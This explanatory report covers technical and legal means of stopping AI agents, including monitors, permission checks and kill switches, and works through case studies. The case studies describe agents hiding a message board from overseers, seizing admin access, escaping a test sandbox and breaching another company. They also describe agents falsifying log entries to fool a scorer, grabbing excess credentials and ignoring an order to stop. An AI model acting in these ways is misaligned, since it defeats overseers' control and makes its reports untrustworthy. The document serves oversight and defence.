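# Agent interventions: technical and legal means of stopping or restraining AI agents in time to prevent harm

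## What counts as an agent intervention

An agent intervention is a technical or legal measure that changes what a particular AI agent or group of agents can do, early enough to prevent or reduce harm. The best-known kind is the kill switch, a control that quickly shuts down an AI system in an emergency. Most interventions are less dramatic, such as a cap on the payments an agent can make in an hour, a cancelled password, or a judge's order to take a service offline.

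Such measures have become more pressing as AI systems have moved from producing text to taking actions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, gives the example of a chatbot that misinforms its user by inventing a fact, whereas an agent that invents a file path can delete the wrong file. Correcting the agent afterwards does not restore the file, so preventing the loss depends on whether someone can intervene before the agent acts.

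### The model and the program around it

Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which on a literal reading includes a thermostat. A much narrower 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires a system to take actions that consistently contribute to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own definition adds that an agent works "with limited external control", and they treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

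In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is anything that lets the system affect the world outside it, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its deployer is whoever puts it to work (often the same party). Perez describes the range of autonomy by the human's role. At the low end, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. Agents are hardest to stop at the high end, where they run continuously and a human can only override them.

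An agent has two easily confused parts, the model and the agent program. The model is the trained network, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it only produces output. The agent program is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and holds the credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys to the accounts it uses. Engineers also call this software the scaffolding or the harness.

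*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such loop, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. The program puts the user's instruction into a prompt, together with a list of available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a closing message. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the tools.

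A model asked to send an email just outputs a request, as Perez points out, and the email goes out only if the program holding the account sends it. Likewise, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect unless the program acts on it. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection work on it whatever the model outputs. In OpenAI's Codex, Bolin explains, the program sends the full conversation history with each request to the model, because OpenAI chose not to rely on the server to remember earlier requests. The model therefore depends on the program for the task's history, and the task stops if the program stops calling the model.

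"The program" is usually several programs, perhaps on several companies' machines. Perez counts the software that drives the model, the connectors to its tools, and the services at the other end. A limit in one of them may leave the others unrestricted. Codex runs the commands from its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted area with its own rules on files and network access, but tools that the user connects from outside servers need their own safeguards. An agent with enough access to a computer might also tamper with the software that is supposed to restrain it, so Perez insists that a stop rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

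### A broad definition and a narrower one

The term "agent interventions" owes much to a 2025 field guide by Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *AI Agent Governance* defines these interventions as "measures, practices, or mechanisms designed to prevent, mitigate, or manage the risks" that come with agents, and sorts them by the outcome each one serves.

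| Category | What the measures are for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Behaviour that fits a principal's values, intentions and interests | Training that matches a financial agent's appetite for risk to its client's |
| Control | Boundaries that the agent cannot cross | A timeout that ends a run after a fixed number of actions |
| Visibility | Behaviour that people can observe and understand | An ID showing that an email came from an agent, and who developed it |
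| Security and robustness | Protection against attackers, and reliable performance in bad conditions | A sandbox that checks whatever enters or leaves it |
| Societal integration | A workable place for agents in law, politics and the economy | A liability regime that settles who pays for an agent's damage |

This definition is very broad. It includes training methods, such as teaching several agents to coordinate in a shared environment, and schemes for giving everyone fair access to agents, which restrain nothing. The breadth suits the guide's purpose, which was to map a young field of mostly untested proposals and show how measures support one another (a liability regime works better when somebody has kept logs). The term also has no settled usage. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "governance interventions"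 and sorts them by where they apply: to the AI system, to the infrastructure around it, or to the user interface.

The wide definition includes measures that come too late to prevent harm, as two of the guide's fictional vignettes show. In one, an agent called Sentinel moderates an online forum and starts flagging legitimate argument about a new law as extremism. When its internal metrics show an unusual rise in flags without a matching rise in user complaints, it pauses its removals and sends a summary to the human moderators, who correct it. In the other, an agent called AdGent places a financial company's advertisements on extremist websites because extremist pages score well on engagement. After public outrage and an investigation, the liability regime makes AdGent's developer compensate the company. Both vignettes illustrate an "intervention", but only the first shows an agent being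 restrained while there is still harm to avoid.

The narrower sense, given at the outset, includes Sentinel's pause but excludes AdGent's compensation. Interventions in this sense differ from general regulation in three ways. An intervention targets a particular agent or group of agents, rather than a class of companies or products. It takes effect before the harm is complete, while general regulation mostly sets terms in advance or assigns blame afterwards. And it changes what the agent can do, rather than what its developer or deployer owes, must disclose or could lose.

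### Six cases

A general licensing rule is not an agent intervention, because it governs a market. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest hybrid licences for fields like law and medicine, which would certify both the human practitioners and the agents they use. Such a rule would apply to every supplier before any agent starts, and it would not change what a licensed agent can do. But withdrawing one supplier's licence because its agent is filing forged documents would count as an intervention, provided the withdrawal took the agent out of service.

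A pre-release evaluation comes closer to being an intervention because it concerns a particular agent and happens early, but it produces only knowledge and leaves the agent's powers unchanged. (Kraprayoon and colleagues do list evaluations as interventions.) If the developer responds to the results by removing the agent's access to the command line, the removal is the intervention, and the evaluation is its trigger, the evidence that justified it.

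A company is fined after the harm has occurred, and its agent can keep running while lawyers dispute the amount. A large enough fine may persuade other deployers to add controls they would have skipped, which in total could prevent more harm than stopping any single agent. Such a fine would be excellent regulation, but it would not count as an agent intervention because it does not stop or restrain the agent that is misbehaving now.

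A rate limit, which caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period, counts as an agent intervention even though nobody makes a decision when it takes effect. The test is when a measure takes effect, not when somebody wrote it, and a rate limit takes effect on every request over the cap. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its principal can read the confirmations. With a cap of, say, five trades an hour, the principal would still own most of the portfolio when they found out, even though the cap would not improve the agent's judgment. A limit that a website applies to every visitor, human or otherwise, is a doubtful case because it slows an agent just as well but is not aimed at agents.

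Revoking a credential is one of the clearest examples of an agent intervention. It affects one agent, takes effect immediately, and removes an ability entirely. It still counts as an intervention even though it does not recall emails already sent or affect the agent's other accounts. Those limits are reasons to take further measures as well.

Some court orders count as agent interventions and others don't. An award of damages doesn't, for the same reason a fine doesn't. An injunction telling a deployer to switch off a named agent immediately does, because it demands the stop itself. It has no effect until the deployer complies, but a kill switch also needs someone to press it. Speed is a more serious problem, since an injunction that arrives after the damage is complete is an intervention only in form. Perez finds that courts and agencies can stop systems once the harm has become visible,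 but are much weaker when small harms need interrupting before they add up, or when a catastrophe unfolds too fast for anyone to build a record.

A law requiring a control should likewise be distinguished from the control itself. Feng and colleagues cite the rule in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada that marketing emails must include a one-click unsubscribe button. The rule makes senders provide the button, but people leave the mailing list only when they click it. Feng and colleagues would like comparable rules for agents. They examined 22 agentic systems and found, among other recurring designs, controls for interruption (the user pauses or stops the agent) and for takeover (the user assumes control of the task). Many developers already have commercial reasons to offer such controls. The argument for requiring them is that developers could otherwise drop them for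 convenience, under market pressure, or because a version without them did better in a trial.

A law that requires AI systems to have a stop control, as EU law already does for high-risk systems, requires an intervention but is not one itself. Feng and colleagues note that the usefulness of an interrupt button depends on how well the system handles whatever was under way when the user pressed it. The system might abort at once, finish the current step, or undo recent steps. A developer could comply with a law that only requires a button without considering which of these the system should do.

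### Whose values, and the difference between disposition and limits

Kraprayoon and colleagues want their interventions to keep agents "in alignment with human values and intentions". However, their definition of the alignment category refers to the values of "a given principal", which may differ from those of humanity at large. An agent that empties pensioners' bank accounts on a fraudster's behalf counts as aligned under this definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also allow that a single agent may serve several principals, and these principals may disagree.

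The agent also reflects the values of its developer, who trains the model and so has a large say in which requests it will refuse. The public's values play a part too, through the law, which expresses them imperfectly. Kraprayoon and colleagues describe a proposal for "law-following" agents, which developers would align with a specific body of law instead of their own or their users' preferences. The concern is that agents may otherwise be loyal only to their users and treat the law as an obstacle to work around. The idea is attractive, but somebody would have to choose which country's law applies and what the agent should do where the law is silent or plainly bad.

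Agents can also cause harm when each one satisfies its own principal. Kraprayoon and colleagues cite a simulation by Hammond and colleagues of two self-driving cars, both built to drive safely and aligned with the people they drove for. One followed American conventions for giving way and the other followed Indian ones, and they crashed in 77.5% of runs.

If only the principal can stop an agent, then only the fraudster can stop an agent used for fraud. Someone other than the principal therefore needs the authority to stop, meaning a legal or organisational right to order a halt or carry one out. But an agent that any offended outsider could halt would be of little use to an honest principal. Work on the agent's values cannot settle who should have this authority, because the dispute is among people.

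Most alignment measures work during training, as Kraprayoon and colleagues say, and a developer cannot retrain a model in the seconds before a bad transfer goes through. Control measures act later, on the agent program and the outside services it uses. Training can make a payments agent wary of unusual transfers, but taking away its bank credential limits what it can do, whatever its disposition. The guide calls such limits "hard" boundaries, a safety net for when alignment fails.

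A good disposition can guide a model even in situations that nobody foresaw and nobody is watching, but it may not carry over to every setting. In 2024 studies cited in the guide, models that had learned to refuse harmful requests in chat no longer refused reliably when running as agents. Users can also train the disposition away if the model's weights are public. A limit works regardless of the model's disposition, but only where someone thought to put it. The Codex sandbox, for example, covers one tool but not neighbouring ones.

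Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, argue that people should find the source of a behaviour before choosing where to intervene. Their test is to vary the agent's prompts, roles and objectives. A pattern that persists probably comes from what the model has learned or from its architecture, while one that shifts probably comes from the circumstances of its use. They warn that a guardrail can make the outputs compliant without correcting the underlying distortion. This is sound advice for repairing an agent, but in an emergency the diagnosis should wait. Someone watching an agent delete a company's records should first take away its write access. The cause should then be found before the agent is restarted, since an agent that gets its access back with its disposition unchanged may well resume the same behaviour.

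Corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, would make every limit easier to enforce. Perez reads the experiments so far as showing that training and instructions cannot guarantee it.

### Four questions about any stop

A limit needs someone to impose it, and that is the part that talk of kill switches tends to skip. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University who also went through some 1,200 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about four fifths of them, argues that the phrase makes stopping sound like an engineering job, a matter of building a reliable red button. Someone also has to decide who may press it and when. Perez breaks the problem into four questions:

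- What is it possible to stop, at what point, how quickly, and with what risk of further damage? Perez's term for this is *technical affordances*.
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection? This is *interruption authority*.
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop? These are the *epistemic triggers*.
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting the stop? This is *epistemic standing*.

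The emergency button on an escalator is one of the simplest cases for all four questions. It stops the escalator at once, usually without making matters worse. Anyone present may press it, and they can see the hazard and recognise it without training.

An emergency stop button can still fail to prevent harm if nobody presses it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that the buttons were there. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, it was stopped within about two minutes.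 One incident cannot prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that the problem in February was not technical.

The opposite failure is an unnecessary stop. An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt and can make riders fall, so escalators have a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary use. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority for a time avoided publicising its emergency stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Making a button more visible makes both rescues and misuse more likely. Engineers can make the stop gentler, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for one timely stop.

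Each of these problems is worse with an AI agent. Halting it at one site may leave it running at another, and any processes it has already started will continue. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it. Perez imagines an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child can see the danger as well as any rider at Davis station could, but has no red button to press. People can also misuse the ability to stop an agent. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

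Whether the evidence justifies an intervention and who has standing to decide are separate questions, though one dispute can raise both. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, citing a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic did not deny that the method existed, but said that it was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides disagreed about whether the bypass was enough to justify a stop and, more fundamentally, about who should have the final say on whether a model is safe.

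Sometimes no single party has all the relevant knowledge. The following month some 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be confined to an internal test, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents.

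## Detecting trouble early enough to act

Three delays come before any stop takes effect. Someone (or some piece of software) has to notice the trouble, someone has to decide what to do about it, and the stop itself has to take hold. Together these must take less time than the harm does:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

A hypothetical purchasing agent misreads a stock file and starts placing a mistaken £500 order every 20 seconds. A clerk notices after ten minutes. The clerk's manager needs five more to confirm that nobody wanted the goods, and an engineer needs one minute to revoke the agent's credential for the ordering account. In those 16 minutes, the agent places 48 orders worth £24,000. If the program running the agent instead pauses it automatically after three suspicious orders, for example because they repeat one another, the company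 loses £1,500.

A kill switch would shorten only the one minute the engineer took. Even an instant switch would have saved this company only three of the 48 orders, while noticing the problem at once would have saved 30.

The company's losses build up gradually, so even a late stop prevents some of them. But an agent that emails a patient list to the wrong address does all the harm in one action, so a useful warning has to come before the email goes out. Other harms are slow but hard to see. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. If its choices are biased, the bias may show only when someone compares many hires, or many companies, and by then it may be deeply entrenched.

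### Who can see what

Chan and colleagues discuss three ways to make agents' behaviour visible. An activity log records what an agent received and did, for people to check afterwards. Real-time monitoring analyses the activity as it happens, and can raise an alarm or block an action. An agent identifier shows that a request or message came from an AI agent, and sometimes which one. It extends the idea of a watermark, which marks text or images as machine-made, to everything an agent does, including booking a flight or opening an account.

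Logs, identifiers and monitoring each shorten a different delay. A log can help someone quickly determine whether an odd transaction was a mistake, but it doesn't help detect problems until someone reads it. With an identifier, a person who has already noticed a problem can find out whom to call, which can save hours if the agent belongs to a stranger. Only monitoring shortens the time to detect a problem, and how well it does so depends on where the monitor is placed.

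| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs the model | All the model's inputs and outputs, if it keeps them | Whether the principal wanted the result |
| Deployer | Its own accounts, the agent program's log and the business outcome | How the same model behaves for other customers |
| Tool provider | Requests to its own service | The agent's instructions, and what it does elsewhere |
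| Victim | Damage, and traces in its own systems | Whose agent did it, and whether it is still running |

A bank may notice an unusual transfer and an email provider an unusual attachment without either knowing that the same agent sent both. The party that runs the model sees the most, but Chan and colleagues point out that it may choose not to store users' data, to protect their privacy. They also worry that monitoring could concentrate power in the companies that do it. When people run a model on rented computers instead of through the developer's service, the developer can't see what the agent does. Chan and colleagues suggest that the owners of those computers could then help with oversight.

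Agents can also start other agents. To stop the first agent from doing further harm, someone may have to stop its sub-agents too. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The company's monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 or 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

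Checking every alarm for five minutes would take 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven people on eight-hour shifts. Any queue delays decisions, and reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every true one tend to check less carefully.

Catching all 10 harmful actions would barely help, because the monitor would still raise 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in twelve would be real. Alternatively, the company could run a slower second check on everything the monitor flags. If that check kept 95% of the true alarms and removed 99% of the 1,000 false ones, reviewers would face about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones a day. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on similar models.

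The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Holding a £500 order for ten minutes does little harm, and software could do it a thousand times a day without human approval. A hospital could not run its appointment system with that many interruptions. It makes sense to respond to weak evidence with a brief pause and reserve a full shutdown for stronger evidence.

The calculation also treats every action as a separate event, which often makes the defender's position look worse than it is. A break-in may consist of thousands of actions, and the defender can detect it by correlating several weak signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the July intrusion this way, using a language model to separate security signals from the daily noise. The correlation between those signals revealed the compromise.

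### Predicting a violation some steps ahead

Sometimes an agent's actions are harmless individually but harmful together. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves the data to a working file, and uses an outside mail service to send the team a message that includes the raw customer data. A monitor that judged each action by itself would probably approve all four.

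As the agent works, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data it has seen (five levels, from none to credentials), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels, from reading files to using the network), and whether its actions are reversible (three levels). The first two can only rise, because an agent that has read a password, for example, can't undo that. Twelve fixed rules assign each of the 60 combinations to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has seen sensitive data and used the network irreversibly counts as "violated" and cannot return to a lower level.

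To turn this into a forecast, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated tasks several times each, collecting 357 runs. They set aside 72 runs for testing and used the rest to count how often an agent moved from one level to another. An agent at "mild" stayed there on 74% of steps, rose to "elevated" on 13%, and went straight to a violation on 13%.

These figures give the risk over any number of steps. An agent at "mild" has about a 24% chance of committing a violation within two steps: 13% on the first step, plus 74% of 13% for staying at "mild" and then committing one, plus about 1% for passing through "elevated" first. Over five steps the chance is 46%. A model of this kind, in which the next state depends only on the present one, is called a Markov chain. The monitor can store all the probabilities in advance, so each check takes less than a microsecond.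 When the predicted risk passes a threshold, the monitor can block the action, ask a human for approval, add a warning to the agent's prompt, or suggest a safer action.

The risk depended heavily on the type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the chance stayed below 5% whatever the agent's level. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each type of task and compared the resulting monitor with simpler ones on the 72 test runs.

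| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags risky tools by keyword | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. That is plenty of time for software that can block the next action. But if an agent takes a step every 20 seconds, the warning comes only 74 seconds ahead, which would be too late for the clerk and the manager in the purchasing example to act.

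Most violations could be predicted from the type of task alone, which makes SafetyDrift's accuracy less impressive. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the other 157 runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the runs so that the test set kept roughly these proportions. A crude rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task from the start, without watching the agent, would therefore catch about 36 of the 38 violations in the test set (94.7%) and wrongly flag about 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), matching SafetyDrift's results. They did not compare SafetyDrift with such a rule, so it is unclear how much the step-by-step tracking added.

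The high share of violations also makes the monitor look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. In a more ordinary set of 1,000 runs with 10 violations, the same error rates would produce about 117 false alarms and 9 true ones. The monitor also cannot read what the agent sends, so it detects that an email followed the opening of a sensitive file but not whether the email contained anything sensitive. Some of the "violations" may therefore be agents that did the job properly, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge. Adding up risk across steps is still a good idea, but it needs to be tested on real work, where most runs are harmless and the type of task doesn't reveal whether a run is a violation.

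*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" in a different sense, for cases where an agent refuses a harmful request in words but later starts on it, often with a harmless-looking step such as inspecting files. Several models did this in the experiments. A monitor that reads only the agent's messages would record the refusal and miss the action, so monitors also have to watch tool calls.

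Many developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models can often recognise a test, and Google found in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that some training makes the written reasoning less informative about what the model does.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

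OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They were supposed to work separately, but in May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal team saw an agent using it as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

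On 27 June a security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator-level takeover. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the incident response did not yet understand what the message board was or why it mattered, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new one.

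Detection had worked, but the staff then made the wrong decision, for which they had some excuse. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so staff could easily take an alarm about network scanning as a sign that the test was going well. Stopping the June run would not have prevented the July attack, which came from runs that OpenAI started later. Holding off new runs until somebody understood the message board could have prevented it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

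The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, they spent about two and a half days inside and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, puts the whole campaign at 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That activity gave Hugging Face many chances to detect the intrusion, and it did. It has since arranged for a serious alert to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

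To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first gave its logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because records of an attack look much like a request for help with one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that would normally take days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which model the agents used.

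The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory, but nobody yet linked it to Hugging Face. At 14:43 agents stole access tokens, which they used to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The alert came early enough to prevent the theft, but only if someone could have understood it and cut off the agents within two hours and 40 minutes. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the message board.

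The two companies found the connection by comparing evidence, nine days after the agents first got in. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. The server name happened to serve as an identifier, but a system of agent identifiers might not have led to the connection sooner, since an agent working with stolen credentials has no reason to present a genuine ID.

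### Reading the records

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the attackers were among about 1,200 agents that had used the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Nobody noticed despite the volume of activity, but the investigation's scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

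They also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts the agent had falsified some entries, so that it appeared to run one command while running another. The cases they found were all small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts OpenAI itself supplied, unless the monitors use a separate record. Either way, a deployer should keep its logs somewhere the agent cannot write to, and should not rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

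Wijk and colleagues also had only six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read the material. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. But they concluded that an investigation of this kind would have been impossible in six days without AI.

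### A deadline for deciding

In June the run continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. OpenAI has since made pausing the default when a serious alarm is unclear. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions across training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

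An hour in total would still be too slow for parts of the July attack. An agent first obtained internal settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and 26 minutes later live credentials were on the message board. But the agents did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, so a pause within an hour of the first leak would have come before the worst of the attack. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it made that estimate knowing exactly what to look for, which the staff on duty in July did not know.

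The rule suits a laboratory, where a needless pause wastes some computing time and delays a result. A deployer whose agents handle payments would lose more from each false alarm and might do better to pause only the suspicious transfers while someone investigates.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release.

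Outsiders cannot control how quickly a developer notices an incident or tells them about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Had the effects been serious, the government would have lost about three months in which to replace credentials, search its logs and look for further damage. A legal deadline for reporting incidents can shorten such delays, but it usually starts to run only when the developer realises what its agent has done.

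## Limits on permissions and human approval of actions

If each action must pass a check before it runs, preventing harm doesn't depend on responding to an alarm in time. The check blocks only the actions that fail it, so the agent can keep running. The natural place for such a check is the agent program, which carries out the model's requests.

### One payment request

In an agent that pays a company's suppliers, the model might read an invoice and output a request to use the payment tool, with a payee, an account number, an amount of £1,800 and a reference. No money moves until the program has checked the request and then used the company's banking credential to instruct the bank.

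Strands Agents' *Interventions*, part of the documentation for a software kit for building agents, lists five decisions that a check can return.

| Decision | What the program does | When it might suit the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Sends the request unchanged | The payee and amount match an approved order |
| Deny | Blocks the request and gives the model the reason | The account is on a list of known frauds |
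| Guide | Cancels the request and tells the model what to fix | The invoice number is missing |
| Confirm | Pauses until a person answers | A familiar supplier has a new account number |
| Transform | Alters the request, then sends it | The reference contains a customer's personal details |

Checking stops as soon as a request is denied, so a deployer can run inexpensive rules first and use a language model to assess only the requests that pass them. Guidance can produce a loop if the model keeps repeating its mistake. Strands Agents sets no limit on these retries and tells developers to make sure the retries end, for example by counting them and denying the request after repeated failures.

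A check can also crash, perhaps because the service that holds the list of approved suppliers is offline. By default, the whole run then fails. A developer can instead have the program treat the crash as a denial, which suits a payment, or as permission to proceed, which suits a logging tool. If the supplier check treated a crash as permission, payments would continue without that check during an outage.

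If a request changes after a person has approved it, such as the amount or account of a payment, the program should ask for approval again. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the action the program executes.

An instruction in the prompt cannot replace a check in the program, because the agent may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

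### Caps, keys and sandboxes

Other limits apply whatever the agent requests. The oldest is least privilege, the security principle that a user or program should have only the access its task needs. The payment agent needs to read invoices and pay approved suppliers. Without permission to add suppliers, it cannot pay a stranger who sends a forged invoice, though it might still pay a real supplier twice.

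Agents sometimes seek more access than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's coding agent, was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Least privilege therefore has to cover every credential the agent can reach, including ones that nobody meant to give it.

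Spending caps are easy to get wrong. If the company caps each payment at £500, the agent can still pay the £1,800 invoice in four parts, and so can a fraudster who has taken control of the agent. With a daily cap of £2,000, a company that takes three days to notice a problem can lose at most £6,000, or £60,000 if ten agents each have their own cap. Rate limits cap the number of actions in a given period. The sample "rate limiter" in the Strands documentation denies every tool call after the tenth but never resets its counter, so it limits the total number of calls rather than their rate.

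A short-lived credential is a digital key that expires after, say, fifteen minutes. A thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it, and an agent that everyone has forgotten eventually loses its access. Expiry doesn't prevent a bad payment made within the fifteen minutes. It also does little if the program renews the key automatically, as it must on a long task, unless someone can switch off the renewal.

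Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The payment agent has to reach the bank, so a sandbox cannot prevent it from misusing the payment tool. Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack. Feng and colleagues propose that products display a sandbox's "health", such as its age and any evidence of leaks. Few products do this. Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should start with features like this that developers have little commercial reason to add.

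### Asking and interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Many products let users set their own rules for when an agent must ask permission. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent might nudge its user towards approval, which is a good reason to have the program, rather than the model, write the request.

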